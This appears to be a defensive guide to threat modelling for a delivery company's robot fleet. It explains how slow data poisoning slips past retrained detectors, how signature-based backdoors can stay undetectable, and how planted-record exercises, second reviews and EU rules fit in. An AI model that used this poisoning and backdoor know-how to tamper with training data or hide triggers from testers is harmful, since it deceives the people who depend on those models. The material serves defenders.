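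The fuller study, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), explains why slow poisoning works. The detector left anything it had flagged out of its next training set, but it didn't flag the small additions, so they became part of the following week's baseline. The fleet's weekly retraining could have the same weakness.

Rubinstein and colleagues ran the slow attack on artificial traffic because real Abilene traffic had changed too much over six months for the detector to work consistently. The 50% figure may therefore not apply to a real network. But the fact that ordinary change disrupted the detector without an attacker is evidence against the rule of thumb.

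The defence replaces averages with medians and similar measures that a few extreme values can't move far. If five motor readings are 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 9.0 amps, the mean is 4.2 but the median is 3.0. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 2.7 amps, while the median distance from the median is 0.1. The new detector resisted poisoning much better than the original and performed about as well without an attack. An attacker who controls more than half the readings can still move the median.

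Later results on industrial equipment are mixed. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) argue in *Can’t Boil This Frog* that one kind of neural-network detector is robust to poisoning even though it keeps learning from new data. But *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes successful attacks on detectors that retrain only on data that raised no alarm. Resistance seems to depend on the detector and the attack, so the company would have to test its own detector.

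A standard way to detect slow change is CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied monitors that compare a moving machine's predictions with its later sensor readings. CUSUM raised false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, because the prediction errors were not steady enough for it. The monitors also missed disturbances that swung evenly above and below zero, and some of the machines failed before any internal monitor responded.

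Attackers can also target drift monitors. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study evasion and poisoning attacks on the tools that detect drift in malware. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) points out that monitoring a model in use also comes late, because harm may occur before anyone diagnoses the model.

The company can still learn from a change by looking at more than its speed. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous week would catch some attacks, as it does for slow changes to a robot's estimated position. Ordinary drift would also fail this test, so the company then needs to find where the change came from. Snow affects most of the robots at once, whereas one labeller's false labels all come from one account. An attacker who controls several accounts can make this difference harder to see, but needs more access to do so.

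### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. The attacker in the paper trains the model, as an outside service might, and so has much more control than someone who only supplies data. The paper proves different results depending on what the tester can see.

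An attacker can use a digital signature scheme to put a backdoor into any model. The altered model behaves normally unless small changes to the input form a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. A tester who can only submit inputs to the original and altered models and see their answers can't feasibly find a single input on which the two differ, as long as nobody can forge the signatures.

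For two simpler kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves before fitting a simple classifier. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. The proofs assume that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, which for the Fourier method include problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

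Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their proofs for testers with full access are narrower than this and don't cover deep networks like the fleet's vision model. Goldwasser and colleagues also don't show that a hostile labeller could plant an undetectable backdoor, and they think backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable.

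The result matters most for weights that somebody else trained. A clean scan can't rule out a backdoor, and further training may not remove one, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes will be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. On a robot, noise strong enough to hide a trigger sticker would probably also hide things the robot needs to see, such as the kerb.

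Prevention is more promising. In *verified training*, the trainer proves that the algorithm ran correctly on the agreed data, with random numbers that the trainer didn't choose. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, and it doesn't help much when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. The delivery company trains its own models, so it could use a simpler check in which one engineer records the data, program and random seed, and another repeats the run and compares the weights. The runs have to be exactly repeatable, which Levine and Feizi achieved by sorting the records and fixing the seeds. Matching weights would show that nobody had tampered with the run, but they would also match if both runs used the same poisoned data.

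To repair a model after a hostile labeller has tampered with its training data, the company needs the ledger to find that person's labels, the original images to relabel, and model weights from before the tampering began. The earlier estimate was that false labels might go unnoticed for 4 to 20 weeks, so the company should keep at least 20 weeks of model weights, labels and images (a million images).

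## Testing, approving and updating the threat model

The delivery company has a data map, a ranked list of threats and a set of controls, and someone now has to decide whether they are enough. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* that threat analysis lacks a "definition-of-done". The company can create its own by writing down, before the review, tests that the threat model could fail.

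### Acceptance tests

Someone who didn't build the threat model should review it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists common failures, including risk models whose figures come from the same experts who later validate them.

1. *Every source has an owner.* The reviewer picks rows from the data map and phones the people named there. An owner who can't say what changed in the data last month is an owner only on paper.
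2. *Every high-ranked threat has a working control or a signed acceptance of the risk.* The reviewer asks to see the control catch something. A control that the company plans to buy doesn't count.
3. *Staff can find and trace a harmless marked record.* Somebody plants one in each source, and staff have a stated time to find it and work out where it went.
4. *A second team finds few threats that the first team missed.*

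The company has to define "high-ranked" in advance. The definition might include any threat with a severity of 9 or more, or with a product whose range extends above 300. Based on the earlier scores, that covers every threat except altered stored files.

A risk acceptance needs a reason, an expiry date and the signature of someone who could have funded the alternative. For example, the head of operations might accept until April 2027 the risk that a laser could hide a pedestrian from the lidar, because replacing 200 lidars costs too much, and agree to reconsider if someone starts selling a ready-made spoofer. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after their owners apply controls. A threat model with no accepted risks therefore deserves more scrutiny than one with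 several.

### Planting marked records

Finding a record and tracing it need separate time limits. Staff find a record when they notice, without a tip-off, that it is wrong. They trace it when they establish where it came from and which models were trained on it. If nobody finds the record in time, the organiser reveals it so that staff can still try to trace it.

| Source | Planted record | What should reveal it | Time to find it |
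|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | One swapped picture in a test copy of the download | The company's stored hashes | One day |
| Fleet images | An ordinary street image signed with a retired robot's key | The server's list of valid keys | One hour |
| Labels | 60 litter bins labelled as bollards | Relabelling by another firm | One week |
| Motor telemetry | Readings from a test robot that under-reports its current | The meter in the charging dock | One day |
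| Live sensors | A misleading cardboard shape on a closed track | Comparison of camera and lidar | One second |
| Evaluation images | One changed label | A hash that covers both image and label | Before the next release |

The organiser identifies the planted records by their hashes, on a sealed list. A visible mark would teach staff to look for the mark.

For the labels, bins and bollards are a safe pair to confuse because a robot should steer around both. The number of false labels matters too. With only 25, the second firm's random 5% sample would miss them all more than a quarter of the time, so a failed exercise could easily be bad luck. With 60, the chance of seeing at least one is

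1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A pass with 60 false labels is still weak evidence that the check would catch a more cautious labeller.

### One exercise, from planting to retraining

The contractor's manager, who knows about the exercise, labels 2,000 images through a test account and deliberately mislabels the 60 bins. The times are hypothetical.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The manager enters the labels, and the organiser seals the list |
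| Sunday | The company trains a model on all 50,000 images |
| Monday | Engineers install it on four robots in the company's yard; the other 196 keep the old model |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | The second firm's results show three bins that the contractor called bollards, all from one account, and an engineer raises the alarm |
| Tuesday, 13:00 | The ledger shows all 2,000 labels from that account, and the training log shows that only one model used them |
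| Tuesday, 14:00 | The team quarantines the 2,000 records so that no training program can read them |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | Engineers check the hash of the previous model, test it on the company's trusted photographs and restore it to the four robots |
| Wednesday | The second firm relabels the quarantined images, and the company retrains and tests the model |
| Thursday | The organiser opens the list and finds all 60 records in the quarantined batch |

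Staff took six days and one hour to find the false labels and two hours to trace them. Both times belong in the threat model, where they can replace guesses about how long tampering would go unnoticed.

The team quarantined the whole batch because the second firm had seen only three of the 60 false labels, and removing just those would have left 57 in the training set. Deleting the batch would have been a mistake because it is evidence and might contain most of the week's pictures of an unusual kerb.

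In a real incident, last week's model may be poisoned too. If a labeller had been falsifying labels for 12 weeks, the company would have to go back 13 weeks, to a model that was not trained on data about the city's new scooters. Engineers would then need to decide whether that model is safe enough to use or the robots should stay in the depot until retraining finishes. ETSI requires developers and operators to test their recovery plans, and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". An exercise like this one also tests whether staff can identify that state.

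The organiser counts records at the end instead of testing whether the new model recognises bins. Sixty wrong labels among 50,000 might barely affect the model, so it could pass that test even if the clean-up had failed.

### How many threats do teams find?

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how accurately and completely teams identified threats with STRIDE. Ten teams of master's students analysed a digital publishing system, and two experts judged their reports against a catalogue of threats. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were valid, but the team found only 36% of the threats it should have found. The strongest team found 53 valid threats and missed 2, while the weakest found 8 and missed 52.

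Some teams analysed larger parts of the system than others, but neither the size of the diagram nor the time spent explained how many threats a team found. Most participants rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers thought the participants didn't realise how much they had missed. A team's feeling that it has finished is therefore poor evidence that its threat model is complete. The participants were students, but they had more training than was reportedly typical at Microsoft, which was two hours at most.

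It is harder to tell whether threat modelling works better than no method. In a follow-up, four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four neglected authentication, even though the assignment asked for it. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, protected logins and session timeouts. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from spending more time with the system.

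If teams miss this much, a second team is useful both for finding more threats and for estimating how many remain. Suppose the first team finds a threats, the second finds b, and c threats are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every threat is equally easy to find, the total number is roughly

N ≈ a · b / c

If two teams list 24 and 20 threats, and 12 threats appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40. Together the teams have found 32, so about eight are probably missing. If both teams work from a diagram that leaves out the street, they will both miss the threats there and the estimate will be too low.

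### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can produce a second list of threats in minutes. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately flawed applications. In its best configuration, their tool covered 65 of the 70 known vulnerabilities, while Microsoft's covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support. An expert decided which threats matched which flaws, and irrelevant threats did not lower the score.

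The best result on the banking application came from merging two outputs, which covered 54 and 52 of its 63 flaws separately and 58 together. If the merged list simply combined the two, they had 48 flaws in common, and the formula above estimates a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. By that estimate the merged list missed almost nothing, but it actually missed five flaws, so running the same language model twice is a poor substitute for a second team.

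Comparisons with human analysts are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two biometric login systems. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three language models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models found some plausible threats that weren't among the 745, but their work lacked an expert's depth and reliability.

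Newer language models may well do better, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on classifying threats to 5G networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling.

Other studies measure qualities that are easier to assess than completeness. Grofsky (2025) compared over 8,000 generated threats with 243 written by experts and found the generated ones similar in meaning and easier to read. This doesn't show how many threats the tool missed. *ThreatForest* (2026) used a panel of language models to grade attack trees drafted by other language models. A judge from a different model family agreed with the panel to within one grade on 97.6% of its grades, but models can agree because they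 miss the same problems.

According to *TRACE* (2026), careless use of these tools produces generic lists, unsupported assumptions about the system, and elegant attack trees that wouldn't work in practice. The delivery company can filter out much of this by requiring every generated threat to specify a row in the data map and an attacker with access to it.

Attacks that depend on people may need extra attention whichever method the company uses. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) reports practitioners' ratings of three threat modelling methods. All three scored lowest on finding socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and technology interact, though the two that explicitly considered attackers scored slightly higher than the third. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of threats, but they support keeping the hostile labeller profile.

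### When to reopen the threat model

| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| A new data supplier | The data map, the attacker profiles and the planted-record test for that source |
| A replacement sensor | Spoofing feasibility, calibration files and whether old training images still suit the new sensor |
| A different retraining schedule | The timing of every check and how long a bad record stays in use |
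| A newly published attack | Which existing attackers could carry it out, and whether it could already have reached stored data |
| An incident or near miss | The trust assumption that failed, similar assumptions elsewhere, and the scores |

Even a schedule change can disable a control. If the company started retraining every day but kept its weekly label check on Thursdays, most new models would learn from labels that nobody had checked.

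The NSA guidance advises companies to consider requiring a new supplier to certify formally that its data contain no known compromised material. Such a certificate doesn't rule out undetected tampering, so the company should still plant a test record. ETSI recommends recording the web address and download time of public training data, so that when a new poisoning attack is reported, a developer can check whether it reached their own dataset.

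Under the same standard, developers and operators have to repeat threat modelling whenever they add or update a configuration setting. A full review every week would be too much work, so a workable compromise is to spend five minutes at each retraining checking whether any source, permission or setting has changed. A full review twice a year can then catch gradual changes that the short checks missed.

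Many threat models fail because a company writes them once, for an auditor, and never opens them again. The reviewer can spot this by comparing the document's last edit with the date of the latest supplier change. Another common failure is testing only known attacks. If every exercise uses mislabelled bins from a single account, staff will get good at finding those but may miss other kinds of tampering. An outsider should choose some of the planted records without telling the data team what kind they are. Teams also delete unlikely attack routes without recording why, so the next reviewer can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

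### What EU law requires

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial inputs, among other attacks. The article doesn't mention threat models, but a company without one would have trouble explaining why its measures were appropriate.

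The Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III or is a safety component of certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

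Delivery robots in the EU would probably count as machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the rules for machinery, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the existing health and safety requirements for machinery still apply in the meantime.

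The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The fleet's vision model probably qualifies, because it keeps robots from hitting pedestrians. The motor-fault model may not qualify if the company uses it only to schedule repairs. False telemetry could still leave a robot stranded on a crossing, so the company shouldn't use the legal category to decide which threats to study.

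### Voluntary standards and guidance

ETSI adopted its standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. The standard's requirements use "shall", but they bind only organisations that choose to follow it or promise to in a contract. It is the closest match to the fleet's needs because it covers threat modelling, records of training data, independent testing and recovery.

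ISO/SAE 21434 is also voluntary in itself, and since it wasn't written for pavement robots, compliance wouldn't prove that one is safe.

NIST states that its cybersecurity practice guides are neither regulations nor mandatory practices. Its catalogue of attacks and its draft guide to data-centric threat modelling are also voluntary for companies. The NSA's joint guidance consists of recommendations too.

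A contract can make any of these documents binding. Under ETSI's standard, a company that uses an outside provider has to investigate that provider and should make sure it follows the standard too. If the delivery company's labelling contract required the contractor to follow the standard, the contractor would be legally bound to do so, which no AI law currently requires.
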